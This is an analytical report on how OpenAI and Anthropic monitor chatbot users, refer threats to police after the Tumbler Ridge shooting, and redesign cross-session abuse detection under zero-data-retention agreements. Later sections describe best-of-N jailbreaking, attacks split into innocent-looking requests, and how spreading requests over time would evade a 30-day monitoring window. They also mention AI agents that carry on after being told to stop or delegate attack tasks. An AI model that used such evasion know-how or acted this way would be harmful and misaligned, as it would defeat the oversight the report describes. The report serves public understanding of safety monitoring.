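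In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI has to explain why it flagged and reviewed the account but decided not to report it to the police. OpenAI is also being sued by victims of an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University over the gunman's use of ChatGPT. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Curley, 2026) reported OpenAI's reply that it could not have known what he planned. OpenAI still has to defend that case in court, and *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that it asked a judge in November to dismiss several amended claims. Saying it could not have known becomes a much harder defence to use once employees have read the conversations.

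A third case relies even more directly on the company's own monitoring. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) quotes part of a complaint by a woman whose former boyfriend was stalking her. She alleges that in August 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated his account, and that a human reviewer restored it the next day. She reported him to OpenAI in November and says it promised to act but did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026. If her allegations are true, the reviewer made a serious mistake, but without the flag she would have had much less evidence that OpenAI knew he was dangerous.

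American law faced a similar problem in the early years of the internet. In 1991, a federal court ruled that CompuServe, an online service, was not liable for defamatory material it carried but had not reviewed. Four years later, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a New York court came to the opposite conclusion about Prodigy, a competitor. An anonymous user of one of Prodigy's message boards had accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, of fraud. The court held that Prodigy was a publisher, responsible for what its users wrote, because it used software to screen for offensive words, had moderators and advertised itself as a family service. After the two rulings, a service that wanted to avoid lawsuits could conclude that it was safer not to moderate at all.

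Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under one part, an online service is not treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provides. Another part protects a service from civil liability for "any action voluntarily taken in good faith to restrict access to" material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable. A service could now moderate its message boards without becoming liable for everything it left up.

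Section 230 is unlikely to protect OpenAI from a claim that it should have called the police. The good-faith clause covers restricting access to material, so it might help if a user sued OpenAI for closing an account, but it does not cover a decision not to call the police. The publisher clause protects a service from claims over information that other people provide. ChatGPT writes its own answers, so the clause probably does not cover them.

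Congress could write a similar clause for monitoring, to protect developers that look for threats and make honest mistakes about what they find. This would remove the penalty for looking, but families like those in Tumbler Ridge could then win only by proving bad faith, and the company holds the evidence for that. The allegation about Lehane shows what such a case would involve. The clause should protect OpenAI if investigators misjudged a difficult account, but not if executives overruled them to avoid bad publicity.

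Another option is the original *Tarasoff* standard, which covers what a therapist should have realised as well as what the therapist did realise. If courts held developers to what a reasonably careful developer would have detected, a company could not escape liability by refusing to monitor its users. But users would be worse off, because developers would have reason to monitor more conversations and report anyone they were unsure about, since a needless report would rarely lead to a lawsuit as large as one over a missed killer. Eby prefers a fixed rule, and has asked for a national threshold for when AI companies must alert the authorities.

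### The lawsuits and the privacy commissioner

Seven families sued OpenAI in April 2026, and 30 people who were at the school during the shooting sued in September. Eby blamed the September suits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province and the local school district later sued too. By November there were 41 suits before Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley in the federal court for northern California.

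OpenAI wants the cases heard in British Columbia. According to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), it argues that the victims, police officers, mental-health providers and school officials are there, as is much of the evidence about causation, and that a California court cannot compel those witnesses to appear. The argument has some force, but the employees who discussed the account worked for a company based in San Francisco. If the cases move, *Tarasoff* will not bind the court that hears them. Corley is due to consider the request on 17 December.

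On 18 November, OpenAI also asked Corley to dismiss all 41 suits. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026), the company argues that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers conversations with chatbots, and that it had no duty to alert the police. It also argues that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, so the law on defective products does not apply.

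According to the motion, Van Rootselaar sent an average of about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 and about three a day from November, and none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. These figures help OpenAI argue that it could not have foreseen this particular attack, but they are less relevant to whether staff should have reported her in June, when they were judging whether she was dangerous at all. The fall in messages is also weak evidence of how dangerous she was, because someone who has finished planning may have less to ask.

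In a separate inquiry in Canada, British Columbia's Information and Privacy Commissioner, an independent regulator, asked OpenAI for details of its policies and of ChatGPT's interactions with Van Rootselaar. According to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), the company did not comply. The commissioner's office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered OpenAI to hand over the information. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order.

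The commissioner is investigating how ChatGPT used personal information in its answers, including whether those answers could influence behaviour, so the inquiry may never address the decision not to call the police. OpenAI may also have sound legal objections to the order. Still, after the shooting the company publicly promised to work with all levels of government, and it is now in court to avoid handing over some of the records a government regulator asked for.

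### The fight over the chat logs

OpenAI also tried to keep the conversations out of public view. The province and the school district objected that this would hide more than 4,000 pages containing over 29,000 messages, and proposed removing only the sensitive parts. Their message count is higher than OpenAI's, perhaps because it includes ChatGPT's replies.

Corley largely agreed with them on 3 December. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that she found OpenAI had not shown compelling reasons to override the public's usual right to see court records. She considered a "blanket" request especially inappropriate because the press had already published many of the conversations.

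OpenAI had relied on the RCMP's continuing investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a US federal law that limits when some electronic services may disclose their users' communications. Corley noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked her to seal anything. OpenAI said that the RCMP had raised concerns in the Canadian courts about disclosure, but the RCMP took no position in Corley's court. Nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest either.

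On the federal law, Corley wrote that OpenAI had "not shown the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT", or to anything Van Rootselaar wrote on her second account. Corley was deciding whether to seal documents, and OpenAI had the burden of showing why she should. Her finding does not mean that the Act can never protect people who use chatbots.

She allowed the parties to remove practical instructions for making explosives or other weapons, and one name from the province's complaint. She refused the plaintiffs' request to remove possible sexual content involving a minor, reasoning that a central issue in the cases is how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor struggling with her mental health.

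According to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), the complaints are due to enter the public record on 8 December with only the permitted redactions. The full logs are in a separate exhibit. The parties have seven days from the ruling to discuss what to remove from it and another 14 to file a joint request, so the complete conversations may not appear before late December.

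The quotations in the complaints should let outsiders compare what Van Rootselaar wrote before June 2025 with the threshold that OpenAI says she did not meet. If she named a place, a weapon and a date, OpenAI's decision will be very hard to defend. If her messages read more like violent fiction, the decision will look more like a difficult judgement that turned out terribly. The full logs could also show whether her second account contained conversations that the classifiers should have caught. To learn what the dozen employees said to one another and who made the final decision, the plaintiffs need OpenAI's internal messages and testimony from its staff, which they are much more likely to get if the cases survive the motion to dismiss.

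## Reporting users to the police since Tumbler Ridge

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI told the authorities more than 200 times that a ChatGPT user might be planning violence. It had loosened its criteria for reporting users since deciding not to report Van Rootselaar. Anthropic reported at least two Claude users in August and September. Both companies made these reports voluntarily, using criteria they wrote themselves, and outsiders can see little of how the companies apply those criteria.

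### From a flag to a phone call

OpenAI described its process in *Our commitment to community safety*, published on 28 April 2026, a few days after Altman's apology to Tumbler Ridge. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* pointed out that the document did not mention the town.

Suppose Martin, a warehouse worker, spends three evenings telling ChatGPT how much he hates his manager, then asks how quickly the police could reach the building. OpenAI's automated systems check what he writes and how he behaves for warning signs. These systems include classifiers, models that reason about the text, and tools that compare content with lists of known material. If the systems flag him, a trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in his earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, decide Martin broke the rules, or pass the case on for closer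 review.

If Martin's breach is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI closes his account. It may also close his other accounts and try to stop him from opening new ones. He can appeal the ban. Most cases go no further.

If OpenAI sees signs of serious real-world harm, it investigates further and rates the overall risk against "structured criteria", which it did not list. Experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people. It did not mention telling users that it has referred them, and an appeal could hardly undo a referral.

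If parents have linked their account to their teenager's, OpenAI may also contact them when the teenager seems to be in acute distress. It tells them only what they need to know to keep the teenager safe and does not show them the conversation. In October, OpenAI announced that it could also notify parents when it suspends a teenager's account over violence, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*.

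The April description leaves out who makes the final decision and whether a manager can overrule an investigator, as the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege happened. Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, later answered part of this in testimony to the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry set up after the murder of three girls in July 2024. He said that experts on the legal team make the judgement calls, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*.

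### What "imminent" means now

OpenAI had published a shorter account in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), two months after it banned Van Rootselaar. The two statements differ in several ways.

| | August 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger that can lead to a referral | Imminent threat of serious physical harm to others | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
| OpenAI's response | It "may" refer the case | It notifies the police |
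| Details the user must reveal | No statement | Target, means and timing not essential |
| Risk of self-harm | No referrals, to respect privacy | No statement about referrals |

The word "imminent" is still in OpenAI's rules. The important change is that reviewers may now infer an imminent risk from what Martin writes, even if he doesn't name a date or a weapon. This makes sense, since people planning an attack have no reason to tell a chatbot when it will happen. But it gives reviewers much more room for judgement, and two of them could reach opposite conclusions about Martin without either breaking the rules.

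OpenAI says its new test would now cover Van Rootselaar. If so, the test must allow for serious dangers that have no obvious date, and "imminent" probably now means something closer to "serious and unresolved" in practice. In that case, OpenAI could help users by replacing the word.

The change on self-harm is harder to interpret. In 2025, OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT were uniquely private. In 2026, it described crisis helplines, the notices to parents and a planned feature that would let adults choose a trusted contact to be told if they might need support. It mentioned notifying the police only about harm to others, so the policy may not have changed. However, OpenAI no longer states plainly in its main description of its process whether it might send the police to a suicidal user. Harm to self and harm to others can also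 be hard to separate, because some attackers intend to die.

OpenAI has since added some milder responses. Under changes announced in October, ChatGPT can become more cautious with a user whose recent conversations show signs of violence, even when the next question looks innocent. It can end a conversation in serious cases, and repeated incidents can lead to a temporary suspension. A suspended user may be more likely than a banned one to return to the same account, where OpenAI can still connect new messages with old ones.

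### Two hundred referrals

OpenAI disclosed the number of referrals on 30 October. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that the company did not say which countries or agencies received the reports, how many concerned a threat to a specific person, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

The figure does show that OpenAI refers users sparingly. It works out at a little over two referrals a day, or about one for every six million of ChatGPT's weekly users. Reporting every flag would produce far more, as the earlier example of false alarms suggests. But a low total doesn't show that OpenAI picked the right 200 people, since it could have missed many dangerous users and reported some harmless ones.

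OpenAI claimed the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports as support. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom the authorities accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days, then released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

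The referral may well have protected a child. But if the farmer spent 54 days in custody before 13 August, his detention began around 20 June, so OpenAI must have reported him before the quarter it was counting began. The case therefore shows what a referral can do, but it isn't evidence about the 200.

OpenAI had a clearer success with a case that began in March. A user named Darren Zhou wrote to ChatGPT about killing his ex-girlfriend, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*. Zhou pleaded guilty in August to charges that included written threats to kill, and received eight years' probation.

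Referrals are now a substantial way for the authorities to learn what people tell ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests. OpenAI made more referrals in the next three months than it had received content requests in those six. Investigators normally have to go through a legal process to get a user's conversations, but the company can decide on its own to make a referral. Its regular figures on government requests are therefore a poor guide to how often it volunteers information.

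OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. It is supposed to include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data", but OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. The most useful addition would be how long it takes to get from a flag to the first human review, and from that review to any call to the police. Even a well-chosen test of imminent danger does little good if nobody reads the flag for weeks, and in April OpenAI did not say how many reviewers it has or give a time limit for their work.

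### Anthropic's referrals

On Friday 14 August, a Claude user wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic reported this to the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account, according to Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026). The man told a local newspaper that he had been joking. By early September, the police had not arrested or charged him.

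Anthropic took more than three days to call the police about a man who claimed to have a rifle and a target, though a spokesperson said the process had worked as intended. Outsiders can't tell whether nobody read the message until then or someone read it promptly and spent the weekend deciding what to do.

A second case shows more about how Anthropic treats threats to strangers, since the first involved a threat to kill its staff, which almost any business would report to the police. Early on Saturday 26 September, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, its reviewers read them and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her at home without incident, and she faces a felony charge. She told investigators that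 she used Claude as a diary, and she reportedly denied that she meant to attack anyone, according to RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*.

Police in San Antonio, Texas, also arrested a 22-year-old man over questions he had asked Claude on 11 August about shooting at a nearby elementary school. The FBI had alerted the police, but it is unclear whether Anthropic had alerted the FBI.

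Anthropic has published general conditions for disclosing data, but they don't set a threshold like OpenAI's. Its privacy policy of 10 September allows the company to disclose data when it believes in good faith that doing so is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property. Its report on government requests for the second half of 2025 uses a narrower standard for emergencies, a danger of death or serious physical injury. The report does not count referrals Anthropic makes on its own initiative.

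Neither standard specifies how likely or imminent the harm must be. The privacy policy could cover a threat to burn down an empty warehouse, but the emergency standard probably would not. Brinsa objects that Anthropic's policies describe what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly, or what happens to conversations that fall just short. Brinsa does not argue that Anthropic should have kept quiet in either case. OpenAI has explained more of these details than Anthropic, although its structured criteria are also secret.

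### The person at the other end

The man in San Francisco and the farmer in Brazil both dispute the company's interpretation of their words. Neither referral has been proven wrongful. The absence of charges does not show that a threat was a joke, and a denial from a defendant's lawyer is to be expected. Still, the two cases show how much can depend on what the developer hands over.

In San Francisco, Anthropic told the police that the user was going to kill everyone at the company but gave them no transcripts, Common Dreams reported. The farmer's lawyer complains that OpenAI supplied only his client's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Sending less of a conversation protects the user's privacy in one sense, but it makes the police rely on the company's reading of it. If Martin wrote about attacking his manager for a crime novel that ChatGPT had agreed to help with, an officer would need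 to see both sides of the conversation to understand that. A developer also has a reason to leave out its chatbot's replies, which might show that the chatbot encouraged the user.

The Florida prosecution was brought under a state law that makes it a felony to send, post or transmit certain written threats in a way that lets another person view them. Someone who writes a threat in a paper diary and locks it in a drawer has presumably not done this, but a message to Claude might qualify because Anthropic's staff can read it. If a court accepts that, the message might be an offence only because the company is able to monitor it. Zhou was convicted under the same statute, but he pleaded guilty, so the court did not have to decide this.

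A referral can do harm even if it leads to no charge. Officers who hear that somebody has bought a rifle and chosen a target will probably arrive armed, and a frightened or confused person may react badly. The police may also keep a record of the visit. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma has warned that monitoring tools flag minorities more often. If she is right, minorities would face more of these risks, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published referral figures that would let anyone check this.

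Sharma's other warning, that people might stop confiding in chatbots, matters for safety as well as privacy. A user who is angry and ashamed might tell ChatGPT about a violent thought and be persuaded to see a doctor. If he expects OpenAI to report him to the police, he may keep it to himself. OpenAI's old policy on self-harm was based on much the same concern for privacy. Nobody has shown how many people have stopped talking to chatbots because of referrals, and many users may not know that referrals happen, like the woman in Florida who apparently thought of Claude as a diary.

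### Should the law require reports?

Some Canadian officials want more than voluntary referrals. Eby is seeking a national threshold, and British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code so that AI companies can be held accountable, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). The federal justice minister's office replied that the criminal law already applies to technology companies as it does to others.

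Their strongest argument is that a company's decision not to call the police can lead to deaths, and that the company has its own interests in that decision. A legal duty would make it harder for executives to put their employer's reputation first. It would also apply to developers that currently report nobody.

The effects of a reporting duty depend on what triggers it. A rule that covered every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police, as the cybersecurity specialist David Bruno argues in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (2026). It would also send false alarms to officers who know less about the conversations than the company's reviewers do. American companies already have to report child sexual abuse material, which is illegal to possess, but most violent talk is legal, so whoever reports it has to predict what the speaker will do.

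A narrower rule could require a report once a company concludes that a user poses a serious threat to others. Most users would not be reported, but the company would still decide whether it had reached that conclusion. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat. If such a finding were enough to trigger the duty, OpenAI would have had to call the police even if its managers disagreed, but if the managers' opinion counted as the company's, the rule might have changed nothing. The law would need to name the person whose judgement triggers the duty and prevent the company from overruling that person for commercial reasons.

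Any penalty for failing to report would also encourage companies to report when in doubt. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian civil-liberties group, makes a similar objection to Canada's current bill in *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*. He expects AI companies to err on the side of caution at the expense of their users' privacy and freedom of expression. His prediction seems fair for a strict duty to report, but it is less clearly right for the bill, which relies heavily on disclosure.

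### The bills in Canada and the United States

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026. The bill would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and behaviour, take emergency measures in crises and publish safety plans, according to the government's official summary, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. A new Digital Safety Commission could audit the companies and penalise those that broke the rules. The summary lists no general duty to report dangerous users to the police.

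However, companies would have to disclose their criteria and processes for notifying the police when a user might harm others, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026). If this had been the law in June 2025, OpenAI could still have chosen not to report Van Rootselaar. But a regulator could have asked beforehand why OpenAI required a threat to be imminent before reporting it, and the public could have objected. Anthropic would have to explain much more than it does now. Some users might learn to leave out whatever triggers a report, though a general description of the test would help them far less than a list of the phrases that a classifier looks for.

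Bruno wants Parliament to go further by requiring companies to test their safeguards and document serious failures, letting a regulator inspect the evidence, and giving users a fair way to challenge decisions. A published threshold is of limited use if nobody checks whether the company follows it.

The bill was not yet law at the end of September. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, expected it to pass and thought it would make cases against AI companies easier to argue, because it would establish what the companies are responsible for. CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots* reports that officials said passing the bill could take a year and setting up the regulator another 18 months. On that timetable, the regulator would start work around the end of 2028. GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* explains that the bill would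 apply only to services above a certain number of users. Someone who wanted to avoid a referral could use a smaller service or run a downloaded model that no developer can monitor.

American proposals focus more on how chatbots treat vulnerable people. California's proposed PAUSE Act would require companion chatbot operators to set up a system for handling "credible crisis expressions", including statements of intent to harm others, according to an analysis on the California State Assembly's website. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act in April. According to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by the senator's office, the act would penalise companies whose chatbots encourage minors to commit violence or harm themselves, and would ban AI companions for minors. A law like this might prevent some violence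 by changing what the chatbot writes, but it would not settle what a company should do about an adult whose messages alarm its staff.

### An independent assessor

Another possibility is to have an independent body assess the most worrying cases before they reach the police. Developers would send it the relevant parts of a conversation, including the chatbot's replies, and specialists in assessing threats would decide what to do. They might call the police, ask a local mental-health team to contact the user, or close the case. This would answer part of Chinmayi Sharma's objection that AI companies lack the training for such decisions. It would also take the final decision away from executives worried about publicity, but only in cases that the developer chose, or was legally required, to send.

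Such a body could connect warnings from several companies about a person who moves from one chatbot to another. That would help with users who return after a ban, but it would also create a central collection of people's most alarming private messages, mostly from users who would never hurt anyone. It would need short retention periods, strict limits on police access and enough staff at weekends, because a second review that took three days would double the delay in San Francisco.

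An independent assessor might be most useful for learning from the results of developers' decisions. OpenAI's public evidence that its referrals work consists of two news reports. An assessor could follow up every referral with the police and publish how many led to a charge, to medical help or to nothing. It could also check a sample of the cases that developers decided not to refer, since a future attacker like Van Rootselaar is most likely to be among them.

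## The 2026 dispute over keeping business customers' data

A developer can report a threat only if its staff can read it. Many large businesses have zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, under which the developer keeps no prompts or answers for staff to read. Banks, law firms and healthcare companies want these agreements because they handle other people's confidential information.

In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its most capable models because ZDR hides attacks that are spread over many requests. Customers objected. In August, OpenAI announced a system that would look for such attacks without letting its staff read customers' data, and Anthropic announced a similar one two weeks later. Both companies now want software to examine customers' data over time, but they have explained much less about what happens when the customer is the attacker.

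### Why one request proves so little

Filters like those on Fable 5 still work under ZDR. Because the developer stores nothing, the customer's software must resend the earlier messages each time, so the filters can score the whole conversation. But ZDR prevents cross-session detection, because the developer cannot connect one conversation or account with another.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* includes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A student or a system administrator might ask either question. Together the questions look more like preparation for an attack, but a developer that has discarded the first conversation cannot connect them.

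Invented figures show how much difference this can make. Suppose that one user in a million is an attacker, and attackers are 1.5 times as likely as other users to send a certain kind of request. Each such request multiplies the odds that the user is an attacker by 1.5, so after *n* of them the odds are about 1.5ⁿ to 1,000,000.

| Requests considered together | Odds that the user is an attacker |
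|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 670,000 |
| 10 | 1 to 17,000 |
| 20 | 1 to 300 |
| 30 | 1 to 5 |
| 40 | 11 to 1 |

One request is almost no evidence that a user is an attacker, but 40 make it very likely. A developer that deletes each request before checking the next only ever has the evidence from one.

The calculation overstates the gain because it treats the requests as independent evidence. A professional who tests companies' defences might send all 40 for the same innocent reason, so the later ones would add little to the first few. If the requests came in ten groups of four, and only the first in each group added new evidence, the odds would be the same as for ten requests, 1 to 17,000. A fair system would also have to count the user's ordinary requests, which make an attack less likely.

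In this example, the developer would need to keep only a running score for each account, not the text. Sanchit Vir Gogia, the chief analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. A score would be much less intrusive than a month of conversations, but also much less useful. If investigators discovered a new method of attack in July, they could not search June's scores for it. They also could not tell from the scores whether one was wrong, or whether two accounts were sending almost identical prompts.

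### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's new rule took effect on 9 June, the day it launched Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company would keep prompts and answers from all Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days on every platform that offered them. The rule affected only organisations that had ZDR. Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations, and older Claude models stayed on their existing terms.

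Anthropic argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Espionage and extortion campaigns are another example. The hackers Anthropic caught in 2025 had split their work into small jobs that each looked legitimate. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a more recent operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords and other credentials from one session to the next.

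The argument is sound, but an attacker could still escape notice under a 30-day window by working much more slowly. If the attacker in the example above spread 40 requests evenly over 80 days, any one window would contain only 15 of them, and the odds would be about 1 to 2,300.

By default, Anthropic's staff could not read the data. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it. Eligible customers could add their own encryption keys and receive records of access to their data. These controls were fairly strict, but customers without those records had to trust Anthropic's log.

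Customers have to accept data retention to use the models. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains that an organisation with ZDR can turn on retention for one workspace, a separate area of its account, and leave it off in the others. Requests to Fable from a workspace with retention off return an error unless Anthropic has made an exception. A law firm could therefore use Fable for its marketing and an older model for its clients' files. This would protect the clients, but the firm would have to do its most important work with a weaker model.

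### What businesses objected to

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic wrote that the rule would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not do the same, but that it was essential for catching attacks spread over many requests. The risk was considerable because Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

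Some of the objections were about cost and paperwork. When a business lets another company store its data, it may have to notify all its customers, change its contracts and arrange audits. A business can do this if the product is worth it.

The legal objections were harder to answer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many customers work under rules about who may see certain information, such as confidential legal advice, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety. If an Anthropic reviewer opened a flagged conversation containing such material, the customer might have broken those rules even if the reviewer acted properly. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* adds that data retention by an AI provider is hard to approve under the GDPR and the European rules on health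 and financial records.

According to Anthropic, though, these businesses generally understood why it wanted to monitor behaviour over time. They already watched their own staff for theft and sabotage and wanted help watching AI agents. They objected mainly to Anthropic holding the data and its employees reading it. This left room for a compromise in which software searched the data and the customer kept it.

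### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its version, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. According to The Next Web, The Wall Street Journal interpreted the move as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers. Early testers included Microsoft and the data company Databricks.

For customers with ZDR, prompts and answers stay on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI's automated systems examine related exchanges together, looking for users who repeatedly test the safeguards, coordinate several accounts or pass off a threat as routine research. They also look for AI agents that go beyond what the user wanted, such as one that carries on after being told to stop. In August, OpenAI was also developing a second option, in which it would store the content itself but the customer would control the encryption keys, and OpenAI's staff would have no copy of them.

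If the system detects a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the risk's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to take action against the customer. OpenAI's staff still cannot read the conversation. A customer that wants to appeal, or to explain why its work is legitimate, can send OpenAI the relevant material.

This protects the content from OpenAI's employees, but makes mistakes harder to correct. At the 11-to-1 odds in the example above, one flagged user in 12 would be innocent. Reading the 40 requests might let a reviewer recognise ordinary security work and dismiss the flag, but the reviewer knows only that the alert is severe and about hacking. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI gave few details about how it would handle false positives.

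### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). It had probably started working on it before OpenAI's announcement. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reported that eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of several large American banks, had spent months working on it with Anthropic. More than 100 customers contributed in all.

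EFS keeps the 30-day window but moves the data into the customer's own cloud account. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the customer holds the encryption keys. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes at a time, looking for signs of sophisticated attacks. Anthropic's announcement also mentions attempts to develop biological weapons capabilities and signs that someone has stolen a customer's login details.

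When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged conversations, but no prompts or answers. The customer's security team, not Anthropic's staff, reviews the conversations and reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*.

Customers have less control over the stored data than this suggests. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the safety records, which can include the model's reasoning as well as prompts and answers, are in a protected format that the customer's own staff cannot read directly. The security team presumably has to find the flagged conversation in the company's other logs. Anthropic may have chosen this format to protect Claude's reasoning, which rivals have tried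 hard to collect. But customers still cannot check exactly what is in the records they store, even though they control access to them.

### The waiver

EFS was not ready in September, so Anthropic gave eligible customers temporary ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1, and later extended it to 5.2. The waiver covers only applications for a customer's internal business, but Anthropic also lets certain products built on Claude offer ZDR to their own eligible business customers.

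The waiver is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in August that retention was essential. EFS keeps the most important part of the June rule, because software can still search a month of data. But for customers who received the waiver, Anthropic gave up the ability to connect separate requests on the same models that had supposedly made this necessary.

Anthropic could reasonably answer that a bank using Fable internally poses a much smaller risk than an unknown customer, and that the real-time filters still apply. It can also withdraw the waiver from anyone who misuses it. But thieves can steal a bank's login details, and Anthropic gave that danger as one reason for monitoring over time. Anthropic probably considered the added risk real but small enough to accept for a few months to keep important customers. That may have been sensible, but it also suggests that "essential" was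 too strong a word in August.

### What the companies have released

OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September, according to iXBT's *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). OpenAI had promised a technical white paper the same month, but does not appear to have published it by early December. The paper should have explained how the system connects exchanges and what prevents OpenAI's staff from reading them.

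Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November, four days after its shares started trading. The investment firm Bridgewater, Salesforce and the payments company Stripe had tested it privately. Customers can use it through Anthropic's own platform, Amazon's cloud or Google's, with Microsoft's to follow. Exame reports that on Anthropic's platform, EFS covers requests sent through the main programming interface, but not uploaded files, batch jobs or sessions of the agents that Anthropic hosts. The gap for hosted agents matters because agents acting on their own are one of the things EFS is supposed to catch.

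The table compares the three designs. Its entry for the June rule applies to customers who buy directly from Anthropic, not through a cloud company such as AWS.

| | Anthropic's June rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content sits | Anthropic's systems | The customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's in encrypted form | The customer's cloud account |
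| Who holds the keys | Anthropic, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
| What the developer learns | Potentially the full conversation | The category and severity of an alert | That there is an alert, and some data about the case |
| Who reviews a flag | Approved Anthropic staff | The customer | The customer |
| Who can act on it | Anthropic | OpenAI and the customer | The customer, while Anthropic can still enforce its rules |

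In September, Anthropic described customer-held storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review as separate options, so a customer need not choose all three. The last column describes the case of a customer that does choose all three.

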